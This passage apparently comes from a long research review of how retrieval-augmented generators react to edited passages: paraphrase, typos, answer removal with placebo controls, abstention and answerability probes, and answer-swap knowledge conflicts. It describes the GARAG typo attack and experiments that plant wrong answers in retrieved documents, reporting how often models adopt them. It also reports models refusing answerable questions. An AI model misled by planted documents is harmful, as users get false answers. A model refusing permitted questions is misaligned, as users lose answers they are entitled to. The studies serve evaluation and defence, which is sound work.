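| Earlier timestamp added | 2.6% | 2.5% | −0.1 |

The paraphrase changed 12% of the outcomes but barely changed average accuracy. Someone who cares about average accuracy can ignore this effect, but it matters if the same question needs to get the same answer next month. JSON and HTML, by contrast, turned many more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

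It is less clear how much of the 12% is due to the paraphrase. Any change to a prompt can alter the outcome when the decision is close, and adding a timestamp, which should be irrelevant to these questions, changed 5% of the outcomes. Using the timestamp as a rough control suggests that perhaps 7 of the 12 points come from the rewording itself, though the two edits used slightly different sets of passages. Prior knowledge made little difference. The outcome stayed the same for 87.6% of paraphrased gold passages when the answer was in Mistral-7B's prior knowledge and for 86.5% when it was not.

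Yang and colleagues also built a smaller benchmark containing only pairs on which both of their main test models had already changed their answers. Because of that selection, Llama 3.1 8B's 10% consistency under style changes does not measure how often style affects answers. The benchmark is more useful for comparing other models. DeepSeek-V3 was consistent on 96.5% of the style changes and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 84.5%, so writing out more reasoning evidently does not guarantee a more consistent answer.

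*Typos That Broke the RAG's Back*, a 2024 paper by Cho, Jeong and colleagues, studies typing errors using GARAG, an attack on both the retriever and the generator. GARAG uses a genetic algorithm, which makes many copies of a document with small character errors, keeps the most damaging copies, then combines and alters them over several rounds. Because the algorithm searches for the most harmful typos, its success rate measures how often a deliberate attack would work, and overstates the harm that the same number of random typos would do in a badly scanned report.

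### Overlap with the question is a different manipulation

Every edit above changes how closely a passage matches its original, but none deliberately changes how closely it matches the question. People often confuse these two kinds of overlap. In the Northfield example, if the user asks "How much did Northfield earn after tax in 2024?" instead of asking for its net income, the share of question words that appear in the original passage falls from 5/7 to 3/9, even though the passage is unchanged.

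*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) reduces this second kind of overlap in the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one relevant sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. The question and needle usually share most of their words, so a model can succeed by looking for the match. NoLiMa's questions share almost no words with their needles. In one needle, a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

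The best models of early 2025 did this easily in short texts, where GPT-4o scored 99.3%. At 32,000 tokens it scored 69.7%, and nearly all the other models fell below half of their short-text scores. Long texts lowered scores far less when Modarressi and colleagues wrote the question in the same words as the needle. Adding an irrelevant sentence that contained the question's keyword made the original task even harder.

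Small models still show the pattern. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) reports that an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B falls from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000 on NoLiMa, but only from 86.4% to 77.0% on a more ordinary question-answering task. The content of the surrounding text matters as well as its length. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the gold passage in the prompt and found that distractors picked by a search lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did.

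NoLiMa's losses may differ from the flat results for paraphrases because the two tests differ in both word overlap and the inference they require. Both used long prompts, with those of Ross and colleagues averaging well over 10,000 tokens. But their paraphrases kept the headings, and presumably most of the names, so a question about a person or a film still had plenty of words to match. Their questions also asked for facts that the page stated outright. NoLiMa removes the matching words and requires an inference, while the direct questions it uses for comparison restore the match and remove the inference. Because both change at once, its falling scores can't all be attributed to missing words.

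### Finding the evidence and reading it

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, October 2026) adapts NoLiMa to partly separate the effect of the lack of shared words from that of the inference. One needle says that a character has been vegan for years. The one-hop question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals, and the two-hop question asks who cannot eat Brandade, which requires knowing that Brandade contains fish. Neither question repeats the word "vegan". The paper tests four needle templates at four positions, so each score below is out of 16.

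| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | Two-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, 1 million characters | Two-hop, 1 million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

In the short text, GLM-5.2 got every one-hop question right but missed six two-hop questions. Since both kinds of question avoid the needle's key word, most of that gap must come from the extra inference. GLM-5.2 did worse on both kinds in the long text. GPT-5's accuracy barely dropped in any condition, so strong models no longer all show the collapse that NoLiMa recorded in 2025, at least on these few templates. Each score covers only 16 cases, so a difference of one or two answers means little (Gemini 3 Flash even did better in the longer text).

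Writing out its reasoning sometimes lets a model make an inference that it fails to make in one step. When Banerjee and colleagues let the models write as many as three sentences of reasoning before a cited answer, two-hop accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 points.

According to their title, finding the evidence is the real problem. In the million-character text, an embedding search had to return 890 of about 5,730 passages before it had all the evidence for every two-hop question, compared with 96 for the one-hop questions. Reading still made a difference once a search had supplied all the evidence, which suggests that it isn't a solved problem either. They compared those retrieved passages with ordinary long text of about the same length that also contained the needle. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, GPT-4.1 did 9 to 34 points worse on the retrieved passages, and GPT-4o did better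 on the retrieved passages at four of the five lengths.

The main support for the title comes from a different test, on questions that need two to four facts from separate news articles. A search that returned ten passages found at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from ten retrieved passages and 86% when it received all the right articles among 20 others. The search had to cover 609 articles, so the comparison shows how much incomplete retrieval lowers accuracy, and Banerjee and colleagues warn against treating it as like-for-like. It would be fair to conclude that retrieval is often the bottleneck when a question needs several facts, but the title's claim is too strong.

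### Why the RARE scores can still be low

The results of Zeng and colleagues remain the outlier, with low document scores in RARE and a significant drop from gold to back-translated passages. The choice of generator does not explain the disagreement. Both experiments included Llama 3.1 8B, and the paraphrases of Ross and colleagues lowered its score by 0.2 points.

The document scores are low in large part because each one averages the results of two edits, and half of each score comes from passages without the answer. But averaging can't explain the drop on back-translated passages, because Zeng and colleagues plotted those separately.

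There is some evidence for harder material as the explanation, because the economic surveys and most of the multi-hop questions in RARE drew lower scores. But difficulty of that sort should also lower the scores on gold passages, so it would explain a *drop* only if rewording hurt hard questions more than easy ones. That is plausible, since a multi-hop answer depends on recognising the same entity in two passages, and a translation might name it differently in each. Zeng and colleagues do not report the comparison that would test this, and Ross and colleagues used only single-hop questions and decline to extend their result to others. Low overlap with the question is a weaker explanation, because RARE's gold passages are short and scores in NoLiMa fell mainly in long texts.

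Back-translation may also have lost some of the answers. Nobody has published a check of this for RARE, and the other experiments suggest very different rates of loss. Ross and colleagues found that about 99% of paraphrased gold pages still supported the answer. SURE used much stricter filters. Its final set for Mistral-7B has 12,477 gold passages for the paraphrase edits and 15,359 for the metadata edits, which hardly touch the text, so paraphrasing seems to have lost about 19% of the passages. Many of the rejected paraphrases were probably harmless, since the filter rejects even a change from "President Roosevelt" to "Roosevelt". If back-translation lost 1% of the answers in RARE, the effect on GPT-4.1's score would be too small to notice, but a 19% loss could lower it by as much as 12 points from its 64.5% on altered questions.

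The scorer may also reject a correct reply that repeats the new wording of a reworded passage. Yang and colleagues compared string matching with a judge model on trivia questions with passages from Bing. The two methods gave consistency rates within 3.7 points of each other, and the judge's were usually lower, so string matching had not exaggerated the models' fragility. But their pipeline had already discarded passages in which the answer's wording had changed, where string matching is most likely to fail, so the result offers only weak reassurance about RARE's scoring.

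If the wording effect is spurious, the most likely causes are lost answers and strict scoring, both of which are easy to check. A judge model given the reference answers could exclude the back-translated passages that no longer support the answer and regrade the replies to the rest. If the drop remained, rewording would be a real problem for specialist, multi-hop questions. For single-fact questions, the near-zero average effect that Ross and colleagues measured is the better estimate, because they checked that the reworded passages still contained the answer.

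## Experiments that remove the answer and keep the wording

Deleting the answer from a passage usually lowers a generator's score, but the drop could come from the missing information or from damage the edit does to the text. If "Northfield reported net income of $48 million in 2024" becomes "Northfield reported net income of XXX in 2024", the sentence loses its figure and gains a string that makes no sense there. Damage alone can lower scores. When Ross and colleagues pruned about half the words from their pages, three generators lost 2 to 4 points although nearly all the answers survived.

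A placebo edit separates the effect of losing the answer from the effect of damaging the text. The experimenter removes the same amount of text elsewhere, measures how far the score drops, and subtracts that from the drop caused by removing the answer. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2026) used this method on systems where a second language model, the rewriter, reads the question and the retrieved passages and writes a summary, which is all the generator sees. Such summaries can raise scores on multi-hop questions by tens of points, and developers usually credit better-organised evidence. Li and colleagues suspected that the gains came from the summaries stating the answer, because about 80% of them contained it word for word.

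### Removal minus placebo

The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, and GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-35B on HotpotQA alone. Each of the four model and dataset pairs was tested with three rewriting arrangements (one model, a different model, or one model followed by a checker), for twelve runs of 1,000 questions each. The source passages always included every paragraph needed for the answer, so poor retrieval could not affect the results.

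For each summary that contained the answer, Li and colleagues made two edited versions. One replaced every occurrence of the answer with the word MASK in square brackets. The other, the placebo, put the same marker in place of a random stretch of text with as many words as the answer. The generator answered from the original and from both edited versions, and the estimate was

effect of the answer = (removed − original) − (placebo − original)

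where each term is an average F1 score. F1 measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. If P is the share of the reply's words that are in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the reply, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows changes in F1, on a 100-point scale, as ranges across the three rewriting arrangements. It covers questions whose answer appeared in both the source passages and the summary.

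| Generator and dataset | Answer removed | Placebo | Removal minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | −37.3 to −44.2 | −8.6 to −12.5 | −28.2 to −32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | −38.8 to −44.9 | −6.3 to −12.6 | −30.7 to −33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, HotpotQA | −37.1 to −47.3 | +1.9 to +4.2 | −41.0 to −49.1 |
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | −48.6 to −65.3 | −1.2 to +0.7 | −49.4 to −64.1 |

Removing the answer lowered scores by 28 to 64 points more than the placebo did, and no 95% interval extended below 25 points. The placebo matters most for Qwen2.5-7B, where comparing only the original and answer-removed summaries would have overstated the effect by as much as 13 points.

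Removal masks every mention of the answer, while the placebo masks only one random span, so a summary that names the answer three times has three masked spans in one version and one in the other. For Qwen2.5-7B, which lost up to 13 points from a single masked span, some of the estimated effect could come from the additional masking. That explanation fails for Qwen3.5-35B, which did slightly better after the placebo than before it. The placebo can also bias the estimate in the other direction. In a short summary, the random span may include something the question depends on, such as the name that links two facts, and subtracting the placebo's effect then makes the estimate too low.

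The placebo's effect also varied between tests. In a companion test of Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered scores by only 3.7 points on HotpotQA and 1.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 12.5 and 12.6 in the matching runs above. This may be because the tests used somewhat different sets of questions. The net effect of removal varied much less, from 28 to 31 points on HotpotQA and from 32 to 39 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

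### Dependence on the answer and the gain from rewriting

GLM-4.7 lost the most when the answer was removed, even though rewriting had not improved its score (73.7 on the source passages, 72.1 on the summaries). The removal effect therefore measures how much a generator depends on having the answer in its prompt, not how much of the benefit of rewriting comes from the answer, which is the subject of the paper's title.

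The choice of questions further weakens the title's claim. In every case used for the main estimate, the source passages already contained the answer, so the rewriter added nothing new. It may have made the answer easier to find in a shorter text, but many people would call that better-organised evidence. This dispute doesn't affect the narrower result that generators lose most of their score when the answer is removed and the rest of the text stays.

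### Putting the answer back

Li and colleagues also tried the reverse edit, adding the answer to the summary for questions where neither the source passages nor the summary contained the answer string. Putting "Note:" and the answer at the start of the summary raised F1 in ten of the twelve runs, by 0.7 to 9.7 points. Putting the answer alone in the middle, as a separate sentence, lowered F1 in nine runs, and the changes ranged from −13.3 to +5.5 points.

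The paper concludes that position matters, but the two insertions also differ in form. The note at the start looks like a hint, while "Ridley Scott." alone between two unrelated sentences looks like a typing error. Testing the effect of position would require inserting the same complete sentence in both places.

Inserting the answer string into summaries that lacked it helped far less than removing it from other summaries hurt, probably because the two groups of summaries came from different kinds of questions. In one HotpotQA run, 252 of the 363 summaries without the answer string belonged to yes-or-no questions. A summary can contain all the evidence for "yes" without containing the word, so inserting the word adds little.

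### The string left in the gap

Before this study, researchers usually tested a rewriter by masking the answer in its summary and comparing the score with the score on the source passages. If the score fell to the same level, the answer string explained the gain. If it stayed higher, the summary seemed to help in some other way. Li and colleagues repeated this test on Qwen2.5-7B with five replacement strings. Brackets show the difference from the score on the source passages.

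| Text given to the generator | F1, HotpotQA | F1, 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages | 23.93 | 17.52 |
| Unedited summary | 54.38 | 62.15 |
| *Answer replaced by:* | | |
| MASK in square brackets | 19.95 (−3.98) | 21.63 (+4.12) |
| REMOVED in square brackets | 15.08 (−8.85) | 13.21 (−4.31) |
| "the answer was removed" | 17.25 (−6.67) | 11.16 (−6.36) |
| "thing" | 14.86 (−9.07) | 9.71 (−7.81) |
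| Three hash signs | 17.34 (−6.59) | 14.19 (−3.33) |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, whether the summary appeared to have a separate benefit depended on which string replaced the answer, an arbitrary choice. With MASK, the summary scored 4.12 points higher than the source passages, but with the other four strings it scored 3.33 to 7.81 points lower. A plausible explanation is that "directed by MASK" resembles a fill-in-the-blank exercise and so prompts the model to guess, sometimes correctly, but nobody has tested this.

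Li and colleagues argue that their main estimate avoids this problem because the removal and the placebo use the same marker, so its effect cancels. That holds only if the marker has the same effect wherever it appears, and a blank in the answer's place may prompt a guess that a blank elsewhere would not. Removing the answer on 2WikiMultihopQA lowered performance by 41 points with the MASK marker and 52 with "thing", so the choice of marker can shift the estimate by about 12 points but can't reverse it. MASK produced the smallest loss of the five markers on both datasets, which suggests that the published effects are, if anything, too small.

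### What deletion by string matching leaves behind

The answer can survive the edit, as with the deletions in RARE. Removing "Ridley Scott" may leave "Scott" or a description that identifies him. Li and colleagues searched 829 edited summaries from 2WikiMultihopQA for shortened names, acronyms and years, and flagged 96 of them (11.6%). Some were false alarms, such as "heart" surviving from "Heart attack", but the search could not detect full paraphrases. Excluding the flagged summaries raised the residual from 4.12 to 5.20 points, so the flagged leftovers don't explain it.

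In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026), experimenters deleted facts from a system's external store. Here too, a paraphrase caused a problem: in one case a reworded entry survived, and the system still retrieved the deleted answer through it.

The edited texts were also unusual because a model wrote each one after seeing the question, which concentrates the text on the answer. In a related test, a rewriter included the answer in 79.3% of its HotpotQA summaries when it saw the question and in 49.8% when it did not. An ordinary retrieved passage contains much besides the answer, and other passages in the prompt may repeat the answer, so the loss of 28 to 64 points does not predict the effect of editing one passage in a typical RAG system.

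F1 scores can also be misleading. Suppose the reference answer is "$48 million". The wrong reply "$84 million" scores 0.5, because it shares the word "million". The correct reply "Northfield's net income was $48 million" also scores 0.5, because four of its six words are not in the reference. "The passage does not say" scores 0, although it may be the best reply available.

Reply length seems to affect scores a great deal. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 23 on HotpotQA's source passages in the main experiment and 65 in a separate run on the full question set, apparently because the separate run limited replies to five words. A generator that gives a long explanation when the text has a gap can therefore lose points even if it ends with the right answer.

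### Memory, abstention and guessing

Li and colleagues' prompt asked only for a concise answer and did not mention abstention, so their scores are weak evidence of how the generators handled the missing answer. When the Northfield passage no longer contains its figure, a generator may answer correctly from memory, justifiably abstain, or make an unsupported guess. A lucky guess is indistinguishable from a remembered answer, especially on yes-or-no questions.

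Park and Lee, in *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), counted these replies separately. They retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each question, identified the questions whose passages all lacked the answer string, and instructed the generators to reply "unanswerable" when they could not find an answer. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Generator | "Unanswerable" | Correct anyway | Any other reply |
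|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.8% | 1.4% | 95.8% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 28.8% | 3.5% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.1% | 2.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 52.4% | 0.1% | 47.5% |

Guesses far outnumbered correct answers from memory. Gemma appeared the most cautious, but it also replied "unanswerable" to 28.6% of the questions whose passages contained the answer, compared with 0.7% for Llama 2. Abstention rates are therefore hard to interpret without the rate on answerable questions.

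In the same year, Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when a judge model rated the passages insufficient. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the contrast with Park and Lee. Joren and colleagues used stronger models, let them reason before answering, and counted a passage as insufficient even if it supplied part of the answer. For example, a passage might list the actresses in a film without saying which of them had played a certain television role, and a model could answer the question by recalling the role. Other correct answers came from questions with few possible answers, lucky guesses about what ambiguous questions meant, and mistakes by the judge.

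Joren and colleagues found that many correct answers remained after they excluded questions the model had answered correctly closed-book. Those answers could still have come from memory. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of the questions when it had no passages, so its closed-book score was zero regardless of what it had learned in training. With passages, it abstained on 18.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues interpret these drops as a sign that any context makes models overconfident. But the percentages appear to cover all the questions, including those that the passages answered, where fewer abstentions are desirable.

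### Newer models and the cost of caution

These results from 2024 no longer describe current models. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B) five highly ranked passages that did not contain the answer. When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. Without that instruction, they still answered only 0% to 3.6%, except for Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, which answered 26.7%.

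The reply format explains part of this result. Every reply had to include a field that read either "answer" or "abstain", so even the prompt without the instruction offered abstention as an option. However, when all five passages were gold, the instruction lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and 45.8% of the 378 answers that became abstentions had been correct.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) designed the questions in *DeclineCraft*, a benchmark based on the wiki of the video game Minecraft, so that models could not answer them from memory. The retriever can search only the wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Those pages contain the answers to 700 of the questions, while another 300 concern features first documented after that date. Thakur and colleagues also asked the models these 300 questions without passages, to check whether any had learned the answers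 in training.

One unanswerable question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, given no passages, made up a value of 8. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and do not count it as an abstention, because an item missing from old pages may still exist today. A looser scoring rule could easily count it as one.

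Providing five retrieved passages raised the average rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 17.1% to 56.4% across 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning. Letting the models request up to two more rounds of retrieval lowered the average to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on answerable questions (68.5% before, 69.3% after). More searching brings in more passages that look relevant, and GPT-OSS 120B, for example, used a passage about one creature to answer a question about another. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra text from that of the extra searches.

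Larger models answered more accurately but did not abstain more reliably, and release date made no significant difference either. Training models specifically to abstain mostly made them more cautious, so they answered fewer questions. It raised one small model's correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

Retrieval can also suppress answers that a model knows. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant for scientific groups, reports that two Qwen models declined to answer when the search missed the relevant document, although they sometimes answered such questions correctly without any passages. Declining is a failure only if the prompt lets the model use its own knowledge.

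All of these studies score one reply per question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that this scoring doesn't account for questions the passages cover only in part. If a user asks for Northfield's income and number of employees, and the passage covers only income, the generator should give the income and abstain on the number of employees. A single label of "answered" or "abstained" can't describe that reply.

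### Answerability in hidden states

A generator that guesses may still process answerable and unanswerable prompts differently. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the prompt or the reply from the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while reading the prompt.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained probes on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters to predict whether a question was answerable and whether the model's answer would be correct. For answerability, the AUROC (the chance that a probe scores a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.97 to 0.99. For correctness, it was only 0.59 to 0.88.

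Those figures come from prompts that contain no documents. The questions are from SelfAware, a benchmark whose unanswerable questions have no definite answer for anyone. Much of the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions is in their wording, since a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner also tested questions from the forum Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. Wording is much less informative there (0.59), and the hidden-state scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.78. The near-perfect figure is therefore poor evidence that a generator can detect when a passage lacks the answer.

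Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, studied prompts that do contain a passage. They averaged the hidden states h for unanswerable and for answerable prompts at one layer and took the difference,

v = mean(h, unanswerable) − mean(h, answerable)

The score of a new prompt is then h · v / ‖v‖, which measures how far its hidden state h lies in the direction v. On held-out questions from the same dataset, the method detected 84% of the unanswerable cases for Llama 3 8B and 82% for Gemma 3 12B. On other datasets, the detection rate fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for an ordinary trained classifier. Adding a large enough multiple of v to the hidden states made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing that direction made them answer without support. The signal therefore affects what the models write.

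Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, tested conditions closer to those of a working RAG system. Each prompt contained a set of five documents that answered the question, failed to answer it or gave conflicting answers. They replaced the real answers with invented ones so that the models could not rely on memory. Probes on 16 models identified the right category in 69% to 91% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. When the models were instructed to refuse or to report a conflict, most stayed near the guessing rate. A few did much better, and gpt-oss-20b matched its probe with the best prompt (82%). The stronger models' typical mistake was to refuse when the answer was present. With instructions, OLMo 3.1 32B recognised 97% of the insufficient sets but only 41% of the answerable ones, while its probe identified 93% and 86%.

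The insufficient sets contained no gold document, so the probe results do not establish that the models detect missing answers but fail to act on them. A probe could succeed just by detecting that no document closely matches the question. Huq and colleagues tried a classifier based on word frequencies, which scored 36%, but it counts words in the whole prompt and cannot measure how well a document matches the question. Lavi and colleagues' data has a similar weakness. Two of their four datasets replace the gold paragraphs with similar ones, and a third, SQuAD 2.0, adds unanswerable questions instead of editing the passages. Running the same probes on gold passages, answer-removed passages and placebo edits would distinguish these explanations, because the match with the question would stay almost constant whether or not the answer was present.

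## Experiments that put a wrong answer in the passage

When the answer is missing from a passage, a generator can rely on memory, guess or abstain. An answer-swapped passage also gives it a specific wrong answer, in a sentence that is otherwise unchanged. The swapped Northfield passage overlaps more with the original than the answer-removed one does, and shares just as many words with the question. The generator has no surface cue to abstain, because the passage does answer the question.

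A swap also makes errors easier to trace. If a generator answers "$84 million" and the passage gives that figure, the passage is almost certainly the source, whereas the source would be unclear if the passage contained no figure. Zhou and colleagues checked this with two small models, using questions that each model had answered correctly closed-book. The models gave the wrong answer chosen for the swap at most 0.3% of the time with the original passages and 50% to 65% of the time with the swapped ones.

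### From swapped names to invented passages

The method comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021). Their software found questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of that answer in the gold passage. In one example, "The United States declared war on Germany" became "The United States declared war on Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany". As a control, some edits replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter.

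Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and computed a memorization ratio,

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. The ratio rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It ignores replies that match neither answer, though, and these were common. A model trained on search queries went back to the original answer at most 20% of the time, but it rarely gave the substitute more than half the time either.

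Much of this reliance on memory came from training the models with a single passage per question. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) tested a reader trained with many passages per question. Its memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

By 2023, the concern had shifted to models relying too heavily on retrieved documents. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in a growing share of the retrieved documents. GPT-3.5 answered 53.2% of the test questions correctly when no documents were altered, but only 24.2% when 35% were altered, which was worse than the 36.8% it scored without any documents. Telling it to find the altered documents before answering made no clear difference.

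Human graders found 84% of Longpre and colleagues' same-type name substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. Even a grammatical substitution can be hard to believe, such as one that describes a war against Taiwan in 1917. Hong and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 write contradictory documents. These are more convincing, but they change far more than the answer, so tests meant to keep the rest of the wording constant still need substitution.

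### One edited assertion under two instructions

The Tomb Raider example came from RAG-Stress, in which Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems: seven large models accessed through an API, four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents trained by reinforcement learning. Live search was off, so every system received fixed documents. The questions came from TriviaQA-RC, HotpotQA and SearchQA.

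For each question, one assertion in a passage that supports the correct answer was edited to support a chosen wrong answer of the same type. The sentence with the answer was also moved to the beginning, middle or end of its passage, while the order of the documents stayed the same. Each question has twelve prompts, which combine two versions of the passage (original and edited), three answer positions and two instructions (Strict and Soft), plus one closed-book prompt.

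Their main measure is the misleading rate. Let K be the set of questions that a model answers correctly closed-book. Then

MR = (1/|K|) Σ_{q∈K} 1[the reply matches the planted answer and not the correct one]

or in words, the share of those questions on which the model adopts the planted answer. Leaving out the other questions matters, because a model that was already wrong cannot be misled in this sense. A reply that mentions both answers does not count as misled.

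The table gives misleading rates in percent on TriviaQA-RC, by the position of the planted answer in its passage.

| System | Strict: beginning | Strict: middle | Strict: end | Soft: beginning | Soft: middle | Soft: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.4 | 20.7 | 19.9 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 19.1 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.3 | 21.2 | 24.4 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 18.8 |
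| Llama 3 8B | 35.0 | 35.4 | 44.5 | 23.2 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Search-R1 (search agent) | 51.5 | 45.7 | 51.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| Average of all fifteen | 31.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 24.1 |

Every system adopted the planted wrong answer more often under the Strict instruction than under the Soft one, on every dataset and at every position. GPT-5.6, for example, adopted an answer planted at the beginning of the passage 20.4% of the time under Strict and 7.9% under Soft. Averaged over systems and positions, the gap ranged from 10.9 percentage points on SearchQA to 13.5 on HotpotQA. When both instructions were reworded and tested on two models, the gap was 7.8 to 11.6 points.

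Some gap is inevitable because the two prompts ask for different behaviour. The absolute rates are more surprising. A system that fully followed the Strict prompt would adopt the planted answer every time, but the average rate on TriviaQA-RC was only 33%. Under Soft, the average was still 21%, on questions the systems had just answered correctly. Some of those adoptions are consistent with the Soft prompt, which tells the model to prefer its own knowledge only when the documents conflict with "well-known facts", and many trivia answers aren't well known.

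With the original passages, average accuracy on TriviaQA-RC under the Soft instruction was within half a point of accuracy under the other instruction in each of the three groups of systems. This may not hold for questions about recent changes, where a model's memory is more likely to be out of date.

The position of the wrong answer had a smaller effect. Under Strict, the fifteen-system average on HotpotQA was 41.3% when the wrong answer was at the end of the passage, 35.8% at the beginning and 32.8% in the middle. SearchQA had the same order (35.0%, 29.3% and 26.9%). GPT-5.6's results hardly varied with position on TriviaQA-RC. Zhou and colleagues also compared positions question by question for two models. Under Strict, a wrong answer at the end did more harm than one in the middle, by 10.9 and 9.6 points, but there was no clear difference between the beginning and the middle. Under Soft,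 there was no clear difference between any of the positions. The extra risk at the end is therefore reasonably well supported under Strict, but the evidence for the rest of the order is much weaker.

Poorly edited passages do not explain the gap between instructions. Annotators checked 1,000 edited passages, including some from medical exams, and found that 88.1% supported the planted answer, kept the relation in the question, read fluently and did not reveal the correct answer. Restricting the comparison to those passages raised the average gap from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

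### Different denominators

Each system's misleading rate covers only the questions it answered correctly closed-book, so the set of questions differs between systems. On 1,000 English medical questions, GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly closed-book and had a misleading rate of 21.4% under Strict. Mistral-7B answered 541 correctly and had a rate of 44.2%. Its rate is about twice as high, but it lost a similar number of correct answers, about 239 compared with 195 for GPT-5.6.

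The sets also differ in difficulty. A weak model's set probably consists mostly of famous facts, while a strong model's set also includes obscure ones it may barely remember. A fair comparison between two models should therefore use only questions that both answered correctly. A single closed-book reply is also only a rough test of what a model knows, especially in a multiple-choice exam, where a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

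### The paired audit

Zhou and colleagues separately audited compressed versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on 500 TriviaQA questions and saved all 13,000 replies. In this audit, "position" means the place of the whole passage among four documents, so its position results test something different from those above.

To weigh the benefit of trusting the documents against the harm, the audit also took the questions each model got wrong closed-book and measured how often the original, correct passage led the model to the right answer. The rates below are percentages, averaged over positions.

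| Model | Questions right closed-book | Misled, Soft | Misled, Strict | Questions wrong closed-book | Corrected, Soft | Corrected, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 338 | 50.5 | 64.5 | 162 | 72.4 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 259 | 54.2 | 63.8 | 241 | 72.9 | 73.0 |

Strict raised the misleading rate by 14.0 points for Llama (95% interval 11.1 to 17.0) and 9.7 for Qwen (6.8 to 12.6). It had no detectable effect on corrections. On the 232 questions that both models had answered correctly closed-book, the increases were 17.7 points for Llama and 9.9 for Qwen, so the effect is not due to the different denominators.

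Llama's misleading rates are much higher in the audit than in the main test, where they averaged 38.3% under Strict and 26.0% under Soft. One possible reason is that the other documents in the audit came from unrelated questions and contained neither answer, so nothing in the prompt contradicted the edited passage. If the other documents in the main test sometimes repeated the correct answer, they would have made the model less likely to be misled. Compression, a different selection of questions and different passage lengths could also contribute.

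### Asking the model to check the passage

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found that telling the generator to verify a passage before using it can backfire. For each of 3,629 questions about dated news events, a language model wrote three passages of similar length: one supporting the correct answer, one supporting a false answer, and one without the answer.

The Baseline prompt lets the generator use both the passage and its own knowledge, and tells it to give the answer it believes when the two conflict. The Verify prompt tells the generator to check whether the passage is sufficient, relevant and consistent, then answer from the passage or abstain. These results are percentages for 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs.

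| Model | False answer adopted, Baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Correct with true passage, Baseline | Correct with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
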